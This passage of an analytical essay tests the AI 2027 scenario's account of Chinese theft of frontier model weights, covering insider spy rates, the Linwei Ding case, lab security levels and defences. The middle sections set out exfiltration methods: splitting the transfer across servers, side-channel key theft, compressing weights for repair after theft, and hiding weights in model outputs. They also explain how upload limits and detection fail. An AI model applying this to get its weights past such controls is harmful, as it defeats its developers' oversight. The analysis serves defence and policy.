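| 1% | Dean's rate for December 2026 | 63% | 87% | over 99% |

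The forecast of some infiltration depends little on the exact rate, as the last column shows. With 2,000 privileged staff, OpenBrain would probably have a compromised employee even if Dean's rate were ten times too high. The rate matters more for smaller groups. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain can reach the top security level for secrets only if no spies remain among its last 100 people. At the poll's rate, there would still be a 30 per cent chance of at least one.

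The poll respondents were considering people chosen to keep spies out, and spies from any country, whereas Dean is estimating Chinese agents in an ordinary company that has done little screening. The respondents may also have believed in a higher rate than 0.36 per cent, because that figure comes from their average answer. If one respondent answers 10 per cent and another 90, the average of 50 implies a rate of 0.35 per cent, but the rates implied by their separate answers are about 0.05 and 1.1 per cent, which average nearly 0.6.

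The calculation also assumes that each person is compromised independently of the others. In practice, spies are recruited through relatives and friends, as Seborer seems to have been, so they cluster. For a given average rate, clustering makes it more likely that a particular group has none. An intelligence service also targets people whose access it wants, and it would try harder if it had nobody. If a company cut its privileged staff from 2,000 to 200, China might direct at those 200 most of the effort it had previously spread over everyone.

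### Willing, coerced and unwitting insiders

In *AI 2027*, 250 people know Agent-2's full abilities in January 2027: 140 capabilities researchers, 25 people in security and monitoring, 15 who test for dangerous abilities, 10 alignment researchers, 10 executives and 50 government officials. A footnote puts "several" spies in this group. If several means at least three, that is plausible only at the high end of the estimates. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of three or more is about 46 per cent. At the poll's rate, it is about 6 per cent.

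The spies differ in how willing they are. Often they are coerced, for example because they have family in China. Coercion can work even on someone who left China because they disliked its government, and a background check that looked only for disloyalty would not flag them.

The insider whose administrator credentials help to get the weights out may be friendly, coerced or unwitting. Dean's count of 20 compromised employees leaves out unwitting helpers, because it includes only people who are actively leaking. It may therefore be too low for weight theft, since any careless administrator could be useful. It may also be too high, because most researchers who know the month's best ideas don't have administrator rights on the servers that hold the model.

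After the theft, the government requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and staff with safety concerns lose their access or their jobs. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps their access and continues sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing. *AI 2027* suggests that the spy might be blackmailed, sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party, or under the mistaken belief that the secrets are going to some other country or organisation.

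In August 2027 the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches this person. By then China knows what Agent-3 can do and how it is designed, and has the plans for Agent-4. China remains two months behind and from then on has to train its models without help from inside OpenBrain.

Going by the poll, there is about an even chance that one spy would remain among 200 or 300 people who have passed a clearance. It is harder to believe that the government could be sure it had caught the last one, because a wiretap can expose a spy but can't show that nobody else is spying. The story's narrator knows there are no more, but American counterintelligence after the war never publicly identified Hall or Seborer, and neither was prosecuted.

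### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented recent theft by an AI company's employee fits this picture less well than it first appeared to. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he then began founding one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by reproducing Google's technology with some changes. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

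Estimates of how much he took have changed over the course of the case. The Wire China reported an allegation that he took 105 trade secrets in more than 1,200 documents, totalling over 14,000 pages.

The documents described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. They covered the design of its custom chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The US Department of Justice's list includes neither model weights nor the new training methods that people usually mean by algorithmic secrets. The material could still have been valuable to a company like DeepCent, which struggles in the scenario to make its mismatched chips work together.

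Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage, meaning theft to benefit a foreign government, in February 2025. At the trial in January 2026, his lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him after three hours of deliberation on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI described the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

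That description lasted less than seven months, until Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that there wasn't enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after the last upload. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

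On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. They came after the ruling that Ding's own link to the Chinese state had not been proved.

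For comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for taking more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. The files were about sensors that detect missile launches, not AI. He pleaded guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice.

Ding doesn't fit Dean's definition of a compromised employee. No court has found that he was a spy or that anyone coerced him, and his lawyers deny that he gave the documents to anyone. He looks more like a would-be founder who took his employer's plans with him. His case is good evidence that one engineer could copy confidential files from one of the world's largest technology companies for about a year, but it doesn't help estimate how many people China has inside the American labs.

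The shortage of convictions doesn't show that the number is low, either. Prosecutors would need to catch the person and prove the link to Beijing, and they failed to prove that link for a man who had advertised his plans to Chinese investors. A coerced employee who recites ideas over the phone would leave far less evidence. The estimate of 20 compromised staff at the end of 2026 has not been publicly tested. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* makes the same assumption, with Chinese spies in every leading American AI company, but it is a second scenario from the same group and not new evidence.

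### The dispute over vetting foreign-born staff

If Beijing can threaten a researcher's parents, the obvious precaution is to vet researchers with parents in China more closely. This would affect a large part of the field, since about 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions come from China, compared with 37 per cent from the United States.

Almost all the people under suspicion would be innocent, even on Dean's highest estimate. If 38 per cent of OpenBrain's 2,000 privileged employees in December 2026 are from China, and all 20 compromised people are among them, then 20 out of 760, or 2.6 per cent, are compromised. If the company removed the whole group, it would lose 37 loyal researchers for every spy, or about 75 at the 2024 rate of 0.5 per cent. Some spies would also remain, because they surely wouldn't all come from China. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all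 born in New York, and in AI 2027 the one spy who survives OpenBrain's clearances isn't Chinese.

The researchers who left would take their knowledge with them, in some cases to a Chinese competitor. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in this way. He was stripped of his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist sympathies, and in 1955 he went to China, where he led the missile programme. In *AI 2027* the clearances do OpenBrain little harm, but only because its AI systems do most of the work by May 2027. A lab that imposed them earlier would lose people it still needed.

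Suspicion can also fall unfairly on people who have done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes linked to Beijing. It ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. Officials said they had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created the impression of bias.

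People who favour vetting reply that the threat is real and comes disproportionately from China. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours (which works out to nearly 900 a year), and that nearly half of its active counterintelligence cases involved China, as California Insider reported. But these cases span the whole economy, and investigators who look mainly for links to China will mainly find cases with such links. Wray's figures justify a serious counterintelligence effort at AI labs, but they don't measure how likely any given Chinese-born employee is to be a spy.

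A better argument for vetting is that clearances don't have to depend on birthplace. Investigators can check everyone's debts, undeclared income, foreign contacts and outside business interests. Such a check might well have revealed that Ding was running a Chinese company while Google employed him. A lab could also tell researchers with family in China in advance what an approach might look like and whom to call. Treating them as suspects rather than possible victims would give them a reason to keep quiet if they were threatened.

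Vetting alone still isn't enough. The poll respondents assumed careful selection and gave a 50 per cent chance that a group of 200 researchers would include a spy. Limiting access reduces the risk at least as much, without singling anyone out. If the rate stayed at 1 per cent, cutting the privileged group from 2,000 to 200 would reduce the expected number of compromised employees in it from 20 to two. Vetting would have to catch nine out of ten spies to achieve the same. The gain would be smaller if China then concentrated on the 200. OpenBrain makes most of its cuts to access only after Agent-2 has been stolen.

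## How does the scenario get the weights out, and why only once?

The two hours AI 2027 allows for the theft of Agent-2 run from the break-in at the first server until the whole file is out, and don't include the years Chinese intelligence has already spent inside OpenBrain. AI 2027 describes a "smash and grab", in which the thieves work fast and accept that OpenBrain will probably notice.

### Getting past the encryption

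The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into the servers that run copies of Agent-2. They take about 4 per cent of the weights from each of some 25 servers and send the pieces to China by separate routes.

OpenBrain protects the weights with confidential computing, which keeps them encrypted in a protected part of the machine's memory. This is an SL4 measure, one level above OpenBrain's own security level.

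*AI 2027* has given two explanations of why the protection fails. In the 2025 PDF edition, the insider's credentials also give control of the protected part of the servers, so the thieves can take both the encrypted weights and the key that unlocks them. In the current web text, the credentials only get the thieves onto the servers. They then use a side-channel attack, working out the keys from traces the hardware leaves as it runs.

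In the PDF account, one well-placed person is nearly enough to steal the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep out exactly that person, but the theft could still happen if OpenBrain had given one employee control of both the machine and its protected part, as a company in a hurry might. In the newer web account, China also needs an unrepaired hardware flaw. Finding and using one takes a capable state, so the theft is harder to carry out, but this version better explains why the protection failed. It also leaves OpenBrain with a harder problem afterwards, because dividing up administrators' powers would stop a thief who relied on one insider but not one who exploited the chips. Until the manufacturer fixed the chips, OpenBrain could only make the file harder to move.

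### The size of the file

The PDF gives Agent-2 five trillion weights at half precision and a file size of 2.5 terabytes. Half precision uses two bytes per weight, so the file should be 10 terabytes. It would be 2.5 terabytes at four bits per weight. Companies do store models that compactly to run them more cheaply, so the PDF may be describing such a copy under the wrong format name. The web text omits the number of weights and puts the file at about 3 terabytes. Dean's table, at one byte per weight, implies about 9 terabytes in February.

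With a 10-terabyte file, each of the 25 servers has to send 400 gigabytes instead of 100. At the scenario's rate of about 1 gigabyte a second per server, that takes just under seven minutes instead of just under two, so the larger file hardly matters.

The traffic is a bigger problem. If all 25 servers send at that rate together, they send 25 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the datacenter's capacity of 100. AI 2027 says that holding each server to this rate avoids a major spike, but a jump of a quarter of total capacity within minutes surely is one, and it would look even larger against the datacenter's normal traffic. The thieves don't need to send the data that fast, though. Spread evenly over two hours, 10 terabytes takes 1.4 gigabytes a second, or 1.4 per cent of capacity.

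The story still works with the corrected sizes, and a slower transfer makes it more believable. It depends far more on the datacenter being able to send 100 gigabytes a second. In Dean's table, a thief would need to move 5 terabytes a month, or about 1.9 megabytes a second, to steal the April 2027 model in time. The scenario's rate is about 50,000 times faster.

### Upload limits

An upload limit caps the data that can leave a datacenter. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send it without exceeding the limit.

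| Rate | Time to move 10 TB | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 100 seconds | Full capacity of the datacenter in the scenario |
| 1 GB/s | 2 hours 47 minutes | One server at the thieves' pace |
| 116 MB/s | 1 day | Sending the weights to one other site every day |
| 1.9 MB/s | 2 months | Dean's deadline for a theft in April 2027 |
| 1.3 MB/s | 3 months | OpenBrain's security after the theft |

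Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for this defence in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A model's weights are huge compared with the text it produces. If a company could serve all its customers while sending out less data than the weights contain, even a thief who controlled every server couldn't get the model out over the network.

Greenblatt proposed shrinking the outgoing text by splitting the system in two. An inner datacenter holds the valuable model, and an outer one holds a weaker model that is trained to imitate it and that the company could accept losing. Because both datacenters have the weaker model, the inner one only needs to send the information that the weaker model couldn't have predicted. The outer datacenter reconstructs the full answer and passes it to the customer, while drafts and intermediate reasoning stay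 in the inner one.

Greenblatt worked this through for an imaginary 100-terabyte model that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. That rate was optimistic. In a small experiment, his colleague Fabien Roger compressed text to less than one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model, and ten times as much as a model the size of Agent-2.

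Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He noted that he wasn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

More recent work suggests that the text can shrink further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly before compressing them. This reduced them to about 3 per cent of their original size, half the size of the original answers when compressed. They also had a small model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions, so the larger model had to send only ten bits. The small model then solved between 23 and 72 per cent of the easier benchmark problems that it had failed and the larger one could solve. But when it answered its own questions,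 it came within about six points of that result on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat it on two. Most of the gain seems to have come from the extra thinking, so the shorter answers are the more useful result for a company that wants a tighter limit.

An upload limit should be easier for OpenBrain than for a company with millions of customers, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and has little text to send out. But its own research requires much larger transfers. OpenBrain updates the weights every day, and by March 2027 three datacenters run Agent-2 while another two train it. Sending the 10-terabyte file to just one other site each day takes 116 megabytes a second, about 60 times the rate a thief would need to steal it in two months. So OpenBrain has to rely on monitoring and encryption to protect those connections, and both have just failed.

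After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its other connections. AI 2027 estimates that a similar attempt would then take more than three months, partly because Agent-3 is a file of around 10 terabytes. But if Agent-2 had five trillion half-precision weights, it was already about that size, and the slowdown comes entirely from the closed connections.

### Compressing the weights first

Greenblatt expected thieves to compress the weights before sending them, and guessed that this would help by some constant factor. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tried to measure that factor in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and the compressed model has to work straight away. A thief can compress much harder, because they can repair the damaged model with further training after stealing it.

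Their method sorts the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest match from a short list of standard patterns. They tested it on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with about 1.5 billion weights, and cut it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired it with a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 per cent of what its developers used. It scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 56.5 for the original. An existing method designed for running models efficiently scored 23.5 per cent, no better than guessing. Random weights given the same repair training also did no better than guessing, so the abilities came from the compressed file.

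Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The top of their headline range, 100-fold, is based mainly on Llama-3-70B, a larger model whose weights stayed close to the originals when compressed to a tenth of a bit each. They didn't fully test how well the compressed model still worked.

The result for the second model they repaired, which has 7 billion weights, is less encouraging for a thief. At about 1.5 bits per weight it scored 48.5 per cent, against 70.5 for the original, though it received only a twentieth of the repair training, which may explain much of the loss. Nobody has shown publicly that a model with trillions of weights still works after this compression and repair, or that it keeps the research skills that would make Agent-2 worth stealing. Still, the errors in the weights got smaller as the models got larger, and China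 would have far more computing power for repairs than the researchers did.

If 1.15 bits per weight worked for a 10-terabyte model, the file would shrink about seven-fold from one byte per weight, or 14-fold from two. OpenBrain's three months of protection would fall to one to two weeks. To get the three months back, OpenBrain would have to cut the permitted rate by the same factor.

Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a theft would take if the thief hid the weights in a public model's ordinary answers. They assumed a GPT-4-sized model of 3.6 terabytes, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, and 32-fold compression. If users receive only text, their formula gives about 16 years without compression and six months with it. If each user also gets one image a day, it gives four months without compression and less than four days with it. A thief couldn't steal Agent-2 this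 way, because it has no public users.

They tested three defences:

- They retrained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent.
- They rearranged the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker could undo this cheaply for a single layer of the model. Recovering a whole model looked much harder.
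- They hid a watermark in the weights of one layer, recording when and where that copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

They recommend the watermark as the cheapest and most effective. But it can't prevent a theft, and OpenBrain could read it only in China's copy, which American intelligence would have to steal from DeepCent's servers. The watermark would be more useful against a thief who sold or published the weights. A lower upload limit would help more in Agent-2's case.

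### Who notices, and when

Agent-1 detects the transfer, but in the more detailed account of the theft, the thieves have either fooled the live monitoring or switched it off. Both can be true if Agent-1 detected the transfer late or used records the thieves hadn't reached.

Even a prompt alarm might not have saved the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks so fast that nobody can step in, leaks over days or weeks that a security team has time to stop, and leaks so slow that the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. The theft of Agent-2 is close to the fast end. People might have two hours to respond, or only seven minutes if all the servers sent their pieces at full speed. To stop it reliably, OpenBrain would need a system that cuts the connections automatically. Each false alarm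 would interrupt its research, and its managers have mostly blocked security measures that cause such interruptions.

An upload limit gives the security team more time to catch the thief, but how much this helps depends on the chance of detection each day. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 per cent, which would let 94 per cent of two-month thefts go unnoticed. At 5 per cent, only about 1 per cent of three-month thefts would go unnoticed, but nearly half of two-week thefts would. Compression shortens the theft, so it also helps the thief avoid detection, provided that sending data at the permitted rate doesn't itself raise an alarm.

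A patient thief could hide the data in the model's normal answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose rerunning requests on a separate, trusted machine and checking whether the answers match. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. But some mismatches are innocent, because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr concluded in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) that such checks can limit a slow leak but can't stop it entirely. Keri Warr, a co-author of all three of these papers on outputs and checking, works at Anthropic, so at least one leading lab is studying the problem.

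Noticing the theft matters even when it is too late to save Agent-2, because OpenBrain closes its connections only once it knows about the theft. Respondents to Dean's poll gave only a 47 per cent chance that the American government would find out within a month. The question didn't specify a smash and grab, which should be easier to notice than a patient theft, and the company might find out before the government. Even so, if the poll is roughly right, there is about an even chance that a month passes without the response meant to prevent a second theft. In the scenario, OpenBrain has built Agent-3 by then.

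### One theft or several?

AI 2027 assumes that China could take the weights only once or twice. A reader who goes by lc thought this naive, because China is determined and well funded and already has insiders who know OpenBrain's systems. lc also asked whether China could copy the model's abilities from its answers, without the weights.

The reply from the scenario's side conceded that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was "very plausible" and that leaving one out had been a toss-up. Two considerations decided it. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and easily make another theft harder, which would also force China to start preparing much earlier. Second, China stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra effort.

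The second point is convincing if a theft takes three months. In June 2027, Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times faster, and DeepCent's own AIs give it the same speedup by August. If China started copying Agent-3 in June, it would have the whole file in September, a month after building something about as good. The theft wouldn't be worthwhile because it would take longer than catching up.

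Compression could reverse this. If the transfer took one to two weeks, DeepCent would have Agent-3 by mid-June, six or seven weeks before it could match that model itself. It would gain even more from Agent-4, which OpenBrain has in September and which makes OpenBrain's progress 50 times faster. At that speed, being two months behind is a much bigger gap than it was in early 2027, so a second theft could be worth more to China even though the gap in months hasn't grown.

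Greenblatt, who had commented on the scenario before its release, came to think that a second theft was more likely than not. He guessed that China would have stolen the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, meaning the reinforcement learning that follows a model's first training on text, and probably the full weights as well. He had become less optimistic about upload limits because companies were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because it seemed possible to compress models further than he had thought. He still considered a single theft plausible. He pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes strong in December 2027, so two thefts would give China two of the three.

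Dean's own figures support Greenblatt's worry about size. The best model's file halves in size between April and December 2027, as better algorithms do more with fewer weights. Unless OpenBrain keeps tightening its limit, each new model takes less time to steal.

The authors accept that closing the connections wouldn't stop an OC5 operation, and they rely on American intelligence to notice China preparing one. That may be reasonable for a large operation, but a thief who compressed the weights could perhaps manage with a smaller one. A second theft seems more likely than not if China can compress the weights as far as the small-model tests suggest, and less likely if it can't.

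In August 2027, some Chinese officials suggest trying again, perhaps by getting someone into a datacenter. An upload limit would not stop this, since 10 terabytes fits on a few drives that a person could carry out. Greenblatt also proposes building the datacenter with a single entrance, searching everyone who leaves, and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another.

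## How secure are the labs in late 2026, and could they hold off a state by the end of 2027?

Dean puts the leading American lab at WSL 3.3 in December 2026. A lab at that level should reliably stop a criminal gang or a rogue employee, and would have some chance of stopping a state. Outsiders cannot measure a lab's security on this scale, but they can compare his figure with other evidence. The companies publish the protections they plan and the attackers they expect to stop, Anthropic has reported some of its own failures, and specialists who work with several labs have given estimates. On this evidence, the labs are slightly below 3.3 and well short of WSL4, the level at which the theft of Agent-2 would be hard to believe.

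### Which attackers the companies plan to stop

Anthropic protects the weights of its strongest models with a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires ASL-3 security to hold against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The security doesn't have to hold against state programmes that single out Anthropic, or against roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

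In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this further by changing a footnote. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its list of updates, the new footnote excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

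ASL-3 would not cover the theft of Agent-2, both because a state singles out OpenBrain and because the thieves get in with an insider's administrator credentials. Anthropic could meet its own standard and still lose its weights this way. ASL-3 also requires less than WSL3, since a company at WSL3 has to stop a determined employee with real access. Dean rated OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in 2024 because he thought they couldn't do that.

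Anthropic left out capable states because it thought ASL-3 models shouldn't add much to the harm such states can already do. That makes sense for biological weapons, the main danger ASL-3 addresses, because a major state has its own biologists. It makes much less sense for a model that speeds up AI research, which would be worth more to a state than to anyone else. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* counts well-resourced state actors among the attackers who would find model weights a valuable target.

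Attackers the standard leaves out may still meet strong defences. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the protections it planned for ASL-3, many of them already in place. No employee would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would give a reason, confirm it with a hardware device, get approval and receive only the permissions they needed, for a limited time. Researchers would work through tools that don't expose the weights directly. The security team would plant fake model weights as bait, sweep offices for listening devices and bring in outside experts to simulate attacks by insiders. RAND's list for SL3 includes software that makes copying hard and a programme against insider threats, and Anthropic planned both. Anthropic may well be at SL3 judging by its list of measures, but not judging by the attackers it promises to stop.

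In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, whatever other companies did. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

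The gap between the columns matters most for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic sets a threshold at which its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that any developer past that threshold make a strong argument that stealing its weights wouldn't help even a top-tier state cause a catastrophe, which it thinks would take security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan for the threshold includes complete logs of its AI development, published risk reports and research projects on very strong security, but it sets no security level. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, when China steals Agent-2 in the scenario.

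Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is only partly convincing for protecting model weights. When several companies have models of about the same strength, a thief can target the least secure, so one company's extra security does little for anyone else. But when one company is well ahead, as OpenBrain is, whether a thief gets the best model depends on that company's security alone. A lab that automated its research first would soon be in that position, and its rivals' poor security would be a bad reason not to improve its own.

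In 2025, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, looked at two other companies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have tightened their policies since, and a company can do more than it promises. But in 2025, none of the three had promised to protect models with dangerous biological abilities against a state that targeted the company.

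The number of such policies has grown faster than their requirements have tightened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. It found that most of these efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some of the practices into law. The count does not distinguish companies that plan for SL2 from those that plan for SL4.

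### What outsiders can see of actual practice

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings lab security staff together with government specialists and datacenter companies. In a May 2025 talk, she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A few of the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the labs don't publish such information. A straight line between Dean's figures gives about 2.4 for that month, which agrees well with her estimate.

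She mentioned in her talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, which suggests that the real level was lower in places. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' report were similarly pessimistic in January 2026.

Dean's forecast of better security in 2026 depends on models speeding up research, so slower AI progress would delay the improvement. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, December 2026 corresponds to a point between June and October 2026 in the forecast, and the score would be 3.0 to 3.2 rather than 3.3. This small correction assumes that security keeps step with AI progress.

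Anthropic's reports on its own failures are the best public evidence of how its controls work in practice. Its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July. According to a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web gave the scale of the gap in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

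The Next Web also describes a break-in on the same contractor platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

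In March, security researchers found that Anthropic had left a store of website material unprotected, so anyone could open nearly 3,000 unpublished files through public web addresses. The files included a draft blog post, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

None of these failures put the weights within reach. An API key lets a person question a model but not copy the file, and a company normally guards its blog drafts less carefully than its best model. But it is worrying that outsiders discovered both the exposed files and the contractors' access, and that the filters were off for eleven months although Anthropic listed them among its main ASL-3 protections. A control on the weights could fail in the same way, and a thief might notice before Anthropic did. Other labs may have similar problems and say less about them. In *Anthropic Risk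 Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

As of early December 2026, no state theft of a leading American lab's weights appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the labs are secure, because Washington has only about an even chance of noticing such a theft within a month, going by Dean's January 2025 poll, and a company or government that did notice might keep quiet.

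Labs also have good reason not to publish the details that would show how secure they are. Anthropic leaves some of them out of the public version of its safety roadmap so as not to help attackers, and gives the full text to its employees and board. Outsiders then have to rely on someone with inside access. Anthropic has begun to embed independent evaluators and plans to propose how governments could support this. But evaluators can't tell from reading the security plans or checking the model's behaviour whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

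Nevo proposes something closer to a real test, in which American intelligence agencies and Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. The results would be much better evidence than any list of controls, but they would accumulate slowly. Placing a lab on Dean's scale takes dozens of attempts, and four a year would yield only two dozen in six years.

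The more than 20 experts from industry, government and research consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also want better testing. When they ranked the most valuable next steps, they put protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and common standards for top-tier attack exercises second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such exercises and audits to AI labs, and they disclose this. The ranking is still reasonable, since without standards a company can call almost any friendly test an attack exercise.

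The leading labs are probably just under WSL3, and insiders are still the main reason. They are a long way from WSL4. Anthropic's target date for its next major round of hardening against weight theft is 1 July 2027, more than four months after China steals Agent-2 in the scenario. By then it hopes to have made a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list. In October 2026 it added the physical security of datacenters to the list because it is now building more of its own.

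### Twelve months to the highest level

Dean forecasts that the leading American lab will reach WSL5 in December 2027, after about 12 months of top-priority government effort. He cites polls he ran as support.

At the November 2024 workshop, 17 of the 27 respondents (63 per cent) agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Five were neutral and five disagreed. Fifteen (56 per cent) rejected the idea that a whole frontier AI effort could reach SL5 in under six months if the government made AI security its number one defence priority, with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion. Six thought it could, and six were neutral.

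These answers support Dean's view that the job is too big for a company alone, but they don't support his figure of 12 months. Someone who thinks the work would take five years would reject "under six months" as firmly as someone who thinks it would take eight. Dean gets his figure from the January 2025 poll, which asked respondents to judge both whether Washington would act urgently after learning of a theft and whether it could reach SL5 within six months. The average answer was 32.8 per cent. A low answer might reflect doubts about politicians, engineers or both, so it is compatible with 36 months as well as 12.

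In the same poll, Washington has a 46.9 per cent chance of finding out about a theft within a month. Multiplying that by the 32.8 per cent chance of reaching SL5 within six months gives a rough estimate of 15 per cent for a quick discovery followed by SL5. If the theft happened in February 2027, the lab would reach SL5 by about September on that path. Slower paths that still finished by the end of the year would add to the 15 per cent. But in Dean's forecast, the theft is a large part of why the government gets involved. If China doesn't steal the weights in early 2027, or steals them unnoticed, the lab probably won't get 12 months of top-priority help.

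### Why the SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029

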